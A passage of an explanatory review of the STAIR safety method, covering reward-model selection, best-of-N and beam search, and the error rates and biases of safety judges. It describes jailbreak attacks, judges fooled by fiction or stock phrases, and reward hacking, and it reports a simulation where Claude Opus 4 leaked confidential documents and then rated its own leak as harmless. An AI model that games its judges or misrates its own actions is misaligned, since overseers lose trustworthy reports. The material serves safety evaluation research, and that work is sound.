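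The StrongReject grader also makes mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran StrongReject's scoring method with a newer judge model on two sets of human-labelled responses. It agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. At that rate, the grader would disagree with people on roughly 45 to 65 of 626 answers. Mistakes that lean the same way for both selectors would mostly cancel out when the two are compared, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel to within a single answer.

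The process reward model came out ahead in all four comparisons. If the judges were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen one time in sixteen, so the process reward model may well be slightly better, particularly on helpfulness. But a lead this small can't support the paper's conclusion that the results "demonstrate the necessity of training PRM".

By the same rule, the gain from selection itself looks real for the model after one round of DPO, where it was more than twice the standard error with either judge. For the fine-tuned model, the gain was only about one standard error.

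### A judge with a head start

The comparison between the process reward model and self-rewards was uneven. The process reward model was built from the final policy, after all three rounds of training, and trained on trees that included the 3,000 jailbreak prompts from rounds two and three. In the experiment, both the answers it chose among and the self-rewards came from much earlier models, which had seen few or none of those prompts.

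The process reward model had also been trained on output from both models. The fine-tuned model generated the trees for the first round, and the model after one round of DPO generated the trees for the second. This matters because process reward models can be easy to exploit when they score output from a policy they weren't trained on, as *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found in mathematics.

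The comparison therefore changes both the form of the judge and the amount of training behind it. A fairer version would have the final policy grade the early models' answers in writing, or would train a process reward model on the first round's trees alone. *STAIR* reports neither. Self-reward nearly matched a judge with two more rounds of training behind it, which if anything counts in favor of self-reward.

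The comparison also leaves out the final model, which is the one a developer would use. Its self-grades may be better than the early models', or it may have come to give high grades to whatever it now tends to write. *STAIR*'s code page offers the fine-tuned and final models for download but lists no process reward model, so anyone running this test would first have to train one.

In the ICML passage, more training also beat both ways of selecting answers. On both benchmarks, one round of DPO helped the fine-tuned model more than either judge did, and two further rounds helped far more than adding selection after the first. A round of training takes a lot of compute, but the developer runs it only once, whereas selection adds compute to every answer. These results support STAIR's training on steps, but they don't help the case for the process reward model, because DPO doesn't use it.

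### Labels from the same source

The process reward model's labels are self-rewards, so it inherits any systematic error in them. If the policy misses the harm in a disguised request so often that a harmful branch gets a higher value than a refusal, the process reward model learns to prefer the harmful branch and will pick it from several candidates fairly consistently at test time. The policy was trained on the same trees, so both models are likely to fail on the same requests.

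The labels also reflect the corrections that the "sorry" rule made during the search. *STAIR* doesn't specify whether the self-reward in the best-of-4 test used this rule. If it didn't, the process reward model had some outside information that the self-reward lacked.

A process reward model can be trained on better feedback than STAIR's. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a safety method in which the policy first identifies the jailbreak strategy in a request, then the user's real intent, then whether answering would be safe. A program compares each step with a known correct answer, and the process reward model is trained on the resulting scores. It can therefore correct the policy's consistent errors. STAIR's process reward model has no source for such corrections apart from the keyword rule.

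### Beam search on the final model

The largest gains from selection came with the final Llama model. The researchers tried best-of-N and beam search with several budgets. In one of the beam searches, the process reward model keeps two partial solutions after each step and the policy writes four continuations of each, which costs about as much writing as best-of-8. The best-known result is for beam search under the two StrongReject attacks, set beside Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which had the strongest defence of the commercial models in the test:

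| Attack | Final model | With beam search | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.7919 | 0.8994 | 0.9129 |
| PAP | 0.9677 | 0.9788 | 0.9589 |
| Average | 0.8798 | 0.9391 | 0.9359 |

Beam search removed about half of the harmfulness left after training. The average rose by 0.059, more than four times the standard error from Wang's rule, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement was on PAIR. The paper describes the result as surpassing Claude, but a lead of 0.003 is a tie, and Claude was still ahead on PAIR.

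This is much better evidence for selection than the best-of-4 table. It is weaker evidence for a *process* reward model, because best-of-N also raised the goodness score by about 0.06, and both methods added a little over three points on AlpacaEval. Best-of-N needs only a score for each complete answer, so an outcome reward model trained on the pairs of complete answers might have done just as well, but *STAIR* didn't test one. *STAIR* also didn't run self-reward on the final model, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on having a trained judge.

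The selection results also don't show whether the judge favors needless refusals, which outside tests found to be common in the final model. StrongReject contains only forbidden requests and AlpacaEval contains everyday ones, so a judge that preferred refusals whenever a request sounded dangerous would do well on StrongReject and lose little on AlpacaEval. *STAIR* reports no selection results for harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would reveal such a preference.

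### The price in time

*STAIR* lists the average time per prompt on its A800 graphics processors:

| Model | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.248 s | 0.266 s |
| Final model | 0.308 s | 0.326 s |
| Final model, best of 4 | 0.628 s | 0.803 s |
| Final model, best of 8 | 1.069 s | 1.489 s |

Four answers took 2.0 to 2.5 times as long as one, and eight took 3.5 to 4.6 times as long. These increases are smaller than the roughly proportional growth in time that the paper describes, presumably because the processors handle several answers at once. The times also imply that the final model wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second, so they are probably averages over many prompts running together, and a single user would wait longer.

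This list does not include beam search. *STAIR* measures beam search's computation only by the number of steps the policy generates, which leaves out the time spent on scoring and the delay while the policy waits for a score after each step. This omission could matter, because *Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance* reports that standard search methods did worse than plain best-of-N on safety, and attributes this to the overhead of calling a process reward model so often.

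## Why does choosing among answers demand a more accurate judge than training does?

*STAIR* argues that self-rewards are too noisy to choose answers at test time, but its experiment was too small to show whether this is true. The argument applies to any judge, and simple arithmetic shows how much a judge's errors matter when it has to pick one answer for one user.

### The cost of noise and systematic error

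Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a perfect judge picks the best of four answers, the average quality of its choice is 1.03, the expected maximum of four draws from this curve. A real judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If the error is noise with variance v, the average quality of the chosen answer is

gain = 1.03 / √(1 + v)

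The scores have a variance of 1 + v, so the highest of four scores is 1.03 × √(1 + v) on average. Only 1/(1 + v) of that variance comes from quality, so on average only that fraction of a high score reflects quality and the rest is luck. Multiplying the average highest score by this fraction gives the formula for the gain.

If the noise varies as much as quality does (v = 1), the gain drops from 1.03 to 0.73, and the judge needs nine answers to match a perfect judge choosing from four. Grading each answer four times and averaging cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the gain to 0.92. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats the same result as an exchange rate. Under these assumptions, a judge's gain equals the perfect judge's gain multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. That correlation is 0.71 for one grading and 0.89 for the average of four.

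Now suppose that half of the error variance is systematic. The judge might overrate long answers, for instance, and do so in every grading. Averaging k gradings then leaves an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k, which never falls below 0.5:

| Gradings per answer | Gain if the error is all noise | Gain if half is systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.84 |

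*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the general rule that averaging k judgements whose errors have a correlation of ρ leaves ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the original error variance. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. A judge that gives every answer one point too many still picks the same answer, so this kind of systematic error is harmless here.

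Voting has the same limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge's repeated votes on one answer are not independent, and it models each answer as having its own chance of winning a vote. If a judge votes for a wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes will favor that answer about 73% of the time.

The gain also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) shows this with a more general formula. If the variance of quality is 0.25 instead of 1 and the noise stays at 1, the judge achieves only 45% of the perfect judge's gain, down from 71%. So if training makes a policy's answers more alike, choosing among them with the same judge will improve quality less.

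### Why rare good answers need a strict judge

The precision of a judge that simply accepts or rejects each answer depends on the share p of answers that are good, the rate t at which the judge accepts good ones, and the rate f at which it accepts bad ones.

precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses this formula in a study of 37 models as judges. The formula means that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f.

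*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges' errors, includes two judges that tend to make opposite errors. A language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to an easy problem, which the policy gets right on 80% of its attempts, and a hard one, which it gets right on 10%.

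| Judge | Accuracy on an even mix | Precision, easy problem | Precision, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 79% | 99% | 77% |

The language model looks dependable on the easy problem, where most answers are correct anyway, but most of the answers it accepts on the hard problem are wrong. The reward model is only four points more accurate on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, yet its precision on the hard problem is more than three times as high. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the reward model was tested on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

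Rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the policy can try again. If the policy attempts the hard problem 16 times, it writes at least one correct answer 81% of the time. But if the system returns a random answer from those the language model accepts, the user gets a correct one only 22% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that figure.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming. They had models write code until it passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran more thorough tests on it. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. With a penalty for wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero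 if the penalty outweighed the benefit of correct code. This matters for safety, where one harmful answer may do more harm than a helpful answer does good, and refusing may be better than choosing among doubtful candidates.

Base rates also explain many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in papers. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are correct. A safety judge has a similar problem on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

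### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which may be highest because the answer is good or because the judge overrated it. In the bell-curve example with v = 1, the top-scoring answer of four has an average score of 1.46 but an average quality of 0.73, so the judge overestimates it by 0.73 on average. With 100 answers, the average overestimate grows to 1.77. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

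In that example, more answers still improve the result, but more slowly than the judge's scores rise. More answers make the result worse when the judge's biggest mistakes are among its highest scores. Suppose a judge scores 95% of answers correctly but gives its top scores to the other 5%, which are bad. It then picks a bad answer whenever there is at least one to pick. The chance of that is 19% with four answers and 92% with 50, even though the judge's accuracy is the same.

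Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a similar judge in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It matched the true reward except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about 50 samples, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also proved that, under common assumptions, true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once as N grows. When it rises and then falls, developers call this reward hacking or over-optimization.

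A race between correct and wrong answers explains the turning point. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out, in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, because it produces more extreme scores. If both groups follow bell curves and the wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

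N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

Suppose a judge scores correct answers 1.5 points higher than wrong ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. It ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 80% of the time, but N* is only about 90. If the standard deviation for wrong answers falls to 1.25, N* rises to over 65 million. The spread of scores among wrong answers can therefore matter far more than the pairwise accuracy that researchers usually report.

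Yano and colleagues used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall with a small Llama policy and OASST, an older reward model:

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
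|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

They then trained a second network to detect answers unlike the policy's usual ones, and lowered the reward for those answers. This raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, however, using the reward model still lowered accuracy, since choosing the most typical answer without it scored 22.1%.

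A stronger judge can avoid the fall in accuracy, at least on some tasks. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used reward models to pick from 8,192 answers to each GSM8K problem. OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the policy alone, while reward models with three and seven billion parameters raised it by 12% and 13%.

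Their theory puts a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is

C/N + ε × √N

C is larger when the policy rarely writes good answers, and ε is the judge's typical error on the policy's ordinary output. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term because the policy is more likely to have written a good answer, but it increases the second because it turns up more unusual answers that the judge may score wrongly. Halving ε allows four times as many samples without increasing the second term. This is a worst-case limit, and many judges will do better.

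*STAIR* chose among only four or eight complete answers, far fewer than in the experiments where quality collapsed, so over-optimization probably had little effect on its best-of-N results.

### Why training tolerates more mistakes

A judge that gets 20% of preference pairs wrong at random will make the wrong choice for one user in five when it chooses between two answers at test time. If the same judge labels 10,000 pairs for training, about 8,000 will push the policy the right way and 2,000 will push it the wrong way. The policy learns from their combined effect, so the random errors mostly weaken the training signal instead of reversing it.

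Training can also skip hard cases. With the noisy judge from the first example (v = 1), the higher-scoring answer in a random pair is truly better 75% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs with a score gap above one standard deviation, about a third of the pairs remain and the judge is right on 92% of them. STAIR uses thresholds to filter its preference pairs this way. A system answering a user can't skip a question when the scores are close, although it could refuse to answer.

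The same dilution can help when developers train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. The highest gain from best-of-N grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data helped less than the last. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This supports STAIR's claim that a process reward model can be steadier than the self-rewards it learns from. But this noise was random, and a consistent preference for wrong answers would not average out.

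*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies further errors that matter little in reinforcement learning. If the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong reward for it barely changes training. Best-of-N is much more exposed to such an error. An answer the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 40% chance of appearing among 512 samples, and if the judge overrates it enough, best-of-N will select it. Shang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified policy, but their experiments with language models also suggest that ranking accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a reward is for training.

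However, a judge's errors can do more harm in training than in selection. Over thousands of updates, a policy can learn to exploit a systematic error, which then affects every later answer. Some of these errors are easy to find. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average. Selection therefore needs a more accurate judge when mistakes are random and rare, but not when they are common and the policy can learn to trigger them.

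### Why score partial solutions?

A judge that can score partial solutions lets the system stop work on bad ones early. If the policy starts 16 solutions of ten steps each, finishing them all takes 160 steps, while keeping only the four that score highest after step 3 takes 76.

The larger benefit comes from building on good steps. Suppose a solution needs ten sound steps, and each step has an 80% chance of being sound. A complete attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing among four attempts finds a successful one 37% of the time. If the policy instead writes four versions of each step, for the same total of 40 steps, and a perfect judge keeps a sound version of each, the success rate is 98%.

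A judge's errors build up in the same way. If it keeps a sound step only 90% of the time, the chance of ten sound steps is 35%, slightly below what the perfect judge of complete answers achieved. Step-by-step selection can bring much larger gains than best-of-N, but it needs a judge that is consistently right across many steps. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models do better than outcome reward models at ranking finished candidates, but not as a reward for reinforcement learning. They suspect that the step scores are too noisy for reinforcement learning because there is too little training data.

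Frequent judging also makes the compute per judgement important. A judge with a scoring head (an output layer that gives a number, as in STAIR's process reward model) needs one pass through the model per solution, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) explains. Writing a 300-token judgement takes 300 passes in a row.

This overhead may be acceptable for best-of-4. But a beam search that scores 16 candidates at each of ten steps needs 160 judgements, or 48,000 tokens of written reasoning. If each step is 40 tokens long, the policy writes only 6,400 tokens of solutions. A scoring head also needs more compute in a search, because it may reread each solution as it grows. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) puts the compute for scoring ten steps at about 5.5 times that for scoring only finished answers, which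 is still much less than writing the answers takes.

The search can also check less often. According to the compute formula in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a search that keeps four solutions and tries four continuations of each would generate 160 steps if it checked after every step, but 100 if it checked after every second one. Judgements would fall from 160 to 80, though a bad step could go unnoticed for longer.

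Written judges use more computation than scoring heads, but Liu and colleagues found them generally more accurate. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) notes that a written judge can use more computation on a difficult judgement, while a scoring head's computation is fixed. The extra computation is easier to justify for a few finished answers than for every step of a search.

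## How accurate are language models at judging whether a response is safe?

*STAIR* reports no error rates for its model's safety ratings, but other researchers have measured how well language models judge safety, beginning with a project at Anthropic in 2022.

### The labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. A language model labeled them instead, guided by written principles that the researchers called a constitution.

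The assistant in training wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A second model was given the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one of 16 principles, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to A and B as labels, so 80% for A was recorded as 0.8 instead of a simple win. They trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant. The labels were close to self-rewards, but not strictly so, because the second model and the assistant were different models from the same series.

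In the first of two tests of the models' judgment, the researchers used 438 pairs of responses that they had written and ranked themselves. About half came from earlier work, and models already picked the better response in well over 90% of those. The other 217 were harder and mostly involved subtle harms, including cases where the model should prefer a harmless and helpful reply to an evasive one. On the full set, the largest models did better when they reasoned before choosing, and their accuracy came close to that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

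The second test used 254 conversations, in which the model had to decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. Reasoning and worked examples again helped. However, the set contained only conversations that two people had rated at the very top or bottom of the harmfulness scale, so it left out borderline cases. The first test mixed harmlessness with helpfulness and honesty. The results show that models could recognise harm, but neither test checked a sample of the 182,831 training labels, so they don't show how many of those labels were wrong.

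Bai and colleagues also found that the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and they got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. STAIR's model also reasons before it rates, but its safety score is always 1 or −1, so an uncertain verdict counts as much as a confident one.

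### Missed harm and false alarms

Recent studies usually report how often a model judge agrees with people, and many of the rates are high. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, a model judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three people on 80 examples and found that the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

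When most responses are safe, though, a judge can often agree with human labels and still be useless at finding the unsafe ones. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge agreed with the human labels for risk 72.2% of the time but found none of the 11 risky items. A judge that called everything safe would have agreed with the labels 79.6% of the time.

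It is more informative to count the two kinds of error separately:

| Judge | Responses judged | Harmful passed as safe | Safe flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 from a jailbreak benchmark | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The same 100 | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench classifier | The same 100 | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | The same 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 855 from agents without memory | 5% | 5% |
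| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 855 from agents with memory | 1% | 17% |
| MLCommons ensemble | 859 to jailbreak prompts | 16% | 38% |

WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier are models trained specifically to detect harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested them on 50 harmful and 50 safe responses, which three people had labelled by majority vote. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses. The sample is small enough that one verdict changes a rate by two percentage points, but ShieldGemma's error rate is far too high to be due to sampling chance.

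The figures for Claude come from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that can keep a memory of earlier tasks. The same judge was much more likely to flag a response as harmful when the agents had used their memory. It missed only 2 of 177 harmful responses but flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, so 39% of the responses it flagged were safe.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, reports the least reassuring numbers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built from several models. The judge looks for refusals, decodes any disguised text, and then scores separately whether the response treats the harm as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. The researchers tuned it to miss as little harm as they could, which raised the number of false alarms, but it still balanced the two kinds of error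 better than the other candidates they tried. Some of its apparent errors may be human errors, because a single person labelled most of the responses. Nine people independently labelled the first 40, and the reliability of the final human verdict on those was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect.

If a jailbreak works on one attempt in five, about 6% of the answers that the MLCommons judge accepts will be harmful, rising to 51% if it works on four in five. The judge's false alarm rate also matters for training, because it is above one third, the point at which STAIR's reward can start to favour needless refusals. These error rates come from responses to jailbreaks, and the judge may do better on ordinary questions.

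Studies don't always calculate a safety judge's error rates from the same total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and describes the judge as rarely too strict. These rates are apparently shares of all 270 responses. The study's other figures imply that the judge missed 26 of about 195 harmful responses and flagged 10 of about 75 safe ones. Both rates are therefore about 13%, meaning the judge was about as likely to flag a safe response as to miss a harmful one.

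Judges err in different directions. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini disagreed with people on 14 of 200 responses, and in 13 of those it missed harm. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one by as much as twenty to one, while another raised false alarms more often. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore train a policy with the opposite fault.

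Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models judge explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Violent text often looks dangerous, but bad financial advice may be polite and well organised, and recognising it takes some knowledge of finance.

### Apologies, style and unfamiliar responses

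A reliable judge should give the same verdict when only the wording of a response changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 general-purpose models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts, each of which three people had compared. The models agreed with the majority of the three on 62% to 71% of all pairs, and on fewer than 60% of pairs about self-harm.

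The researchers then altered responses in ways that made them no safer. For example, they took a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real and added an apology and a refusal in front, leaving the tweets as they were. In one test, each judge compared a response with its own altered copy, so the right verdict was always a tie. In a second, more realistic test, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much altering one model's responses changed its win rate. The table gives the largest effect on any judge, in percentage points:

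| Alteration | Preference between original and altered copy | Shift in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | 97 in favour | 15 in favour |
| Order of the two responses | 64 for the first | 29 for the second |
| Invented source | 48 against | 8 against |
| Longer wording, same meaning | 25 against | 2 against |
| Offer of further help at the end | 17 against | 2 in favour |

Apologies affected GPT-4 Turbo the most, and it chose the apologetic copy almost every time. Most of the other judges also tended to choose that copy, though one tended to choose the copy without an apology and another was barely affected. An apology usually comes with a real refusal, so a judge can score well on ordinary data by checking for an apology. STAIR's keyword rule for "sorry" relies on the same association.

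Length had little effect on the judges' preferences when the meaning stayed the same. Judges in earlier studies had seemed to prefer longer answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in those studies may also have been better.

These biases were systematic and much larger than the noise. When the researchers repeated the same comparisons with randomness turned off, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, more than any other judge, but no model's win rate moved by as much as one point. Combining three judges with partly opposite biases made the verdicts steadier, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected them.

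Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite each response as a list, a news report or a story, then asked people to label the new versions without seeing the old labels. The human labels hardly changed. Lists made the four judges slightly more accurate, but stories made three of them miss more harmful responses. The share of harmful responses judged safe rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more safe responses as harmful when they were written as stories. Jailbreaks often use fiction, so a self-judging policy will often have to judge stories in the cases that matter most.

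Another test used responses deliberately altered to mislead the judges. All four judges missed more harmful responses under at least one of the alterations, and WildGuard, originally the most accurate, judged every harmful response safe under one of them.

Judges do worst on strange responses produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the responses. StrongReject's trained evaluator had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human labelers agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, four other safety judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, correctly judged 45% of Llama's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

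That result comes from a hard sample, so it doesn't mean that safety judges are useless in general. The selection removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easy cases, and kept many responses that one judge had already misjudged. But a developer who wants a second opinion on flagged responses would face a similar mix.

### Is a model lenient towards its own answers?

These errors can affect any judge, but self-reward adds the possibility that a model favours its own work. A high self-grade doesn't prove favouritism, because the model's answer may be better. A fair test has to hold the response fixed and change only whether it appears to be the model's own.

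In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models. Each model wrote a piece of code or took an action such as forwarding an email, then rated its correctness or risk from 0 to 10. In one condition, the researchers asked for the rating in the same conversation, so the work was plainly the model's own. In another, they pasted the same work into a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it.

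Models were often more lenient in the original conversation than in a new one, especially towards bad work. In a new conversation, they gave a higher rating 99% of the time to code that passed its tests than to code that failed. This fell to 92% when a follow-up question asked for the rating, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it judged the code as its own. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help.

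The leniency seems to come from the structure of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its average score by less than half a point. The leniency was much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers inserted another model's work into the conversation as if the judge had written it. Tests on ready-made examples can therefore make a self-judge look better than it will be in use.

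STAIR's safety prompt presents the question and answer as material to assess, which is closer to asking for a grade in a new conversation than to asking in a follow-up question. This form of leniency is therefore probably a small problem for STAIR. It would be a larger problem for a system that saved computation by asking for a grade at the end of the same conversation.

A model may still prefer its own answer in a fresh context if it recognises the style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) distinguishes deserved preference from harmful preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer. Harmful preference was fairly strongly correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own answer (r = 0.63). The more capable judge in the study was more accurate overall but still showed harmful preference. These errors concerned correctness, however, and a judge may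 behave differently when assessing safety.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own family when rating safety is mixed, and it concerns families of models rather than single models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusted statistically for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, and found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, found no sign of favouritism when a Gemini model rechecked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The two judges agreed on 60% of replies from an OpenAI counsellor and 62% of those from a Gemini counsellor. This is a weak test because agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient, and agreement was low for every counsellor.

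### Why safety has no answer key

A developer can check a judge's verdict on a math problem against a reference answer, but can only compare a safety verdict with other verdicts, usually from people, who sometimes disagree. If two human raters agree on 89% of responses, a judge that agrees with them 87% of the time may be about as accurate as this test can show.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a recipe would really produce a poison, but much of it is about where to draw the line between safe and unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about alcohol, which is acceptable in many countries but not in others. A newspaper may need descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should avoid. The same response can therefore be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so two judges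 can disagree without either being mistaken.

In principle, a developer can define what counts as safe by writing a policy into the judge's prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges follow such policies by giving 13 models altered versions. One allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy measured against the standard policy, which suggests that they had been applying a boundary between safe and unsafe learned in training.

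The judges could understand the altered policies. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the definitions, the judges followed those policies more than twice as well. A self-rewarding system may have the same problem. STAIR's model, for instance, may apply the standard its original developer taught it instead of the strict rule in its safety prompt. Neutral labels would be simple to try in such a system, although they could also make the judge easier to mislead.

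### The shared blind spot

If a model answers a dangerous request because it doesn't know a slang term or recognize that the request is disguised, it may misjudge its own answer for the same reason. Its benchmark scores could therefore overstate how well it judges its own responses. Suppose a model misses 10% of harmful responses on a test set written by other models, then writes 100 harmful answers of its own. At the same rate, it would miss 10 of them. But suppose it wrote 60 of the 100 because it misunderstood the request, and it misunderstands half of those requests again when judging its answers. It would miss those 30 and about 4 of the other 40, for a miss rate of about 34%.

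Gaps in knowledge make judges less accurate. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of most of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by about 10%. The judges mainly assessed users' requests, but a model that misunderstands a request is likely to have trouble judging the reply.

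Even unrelated models can misjudge the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* picked out responses that all but one of its judges had misjudged, and found that the remaining judge was usually wrong too, with accuracy as low as 17%. If different models make the same mistakes this often, a model and its own copy probably do so at least as often. Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee avoiding the problem either.

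There is good evidence that models often recognise harm in what they have just written. In *Constitutional AI*, a model trained only to be helpful recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. When asked to criticise its reply, it said that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and then wrote a new reply advising against it. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, even though the criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The instructions helped, since many of them told the model to find what was harmful, whereas a judge has to decide whether anything is harmful at all.

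In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, which did not give this hint, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents in a simulated office, then rated the leak 0 out of 10 for risk in the same conversation. Shown the same action in a new conversation, it rated the risk at 9 or 10. The low rating therefore did not come from a fixed inability to recognise the danger.

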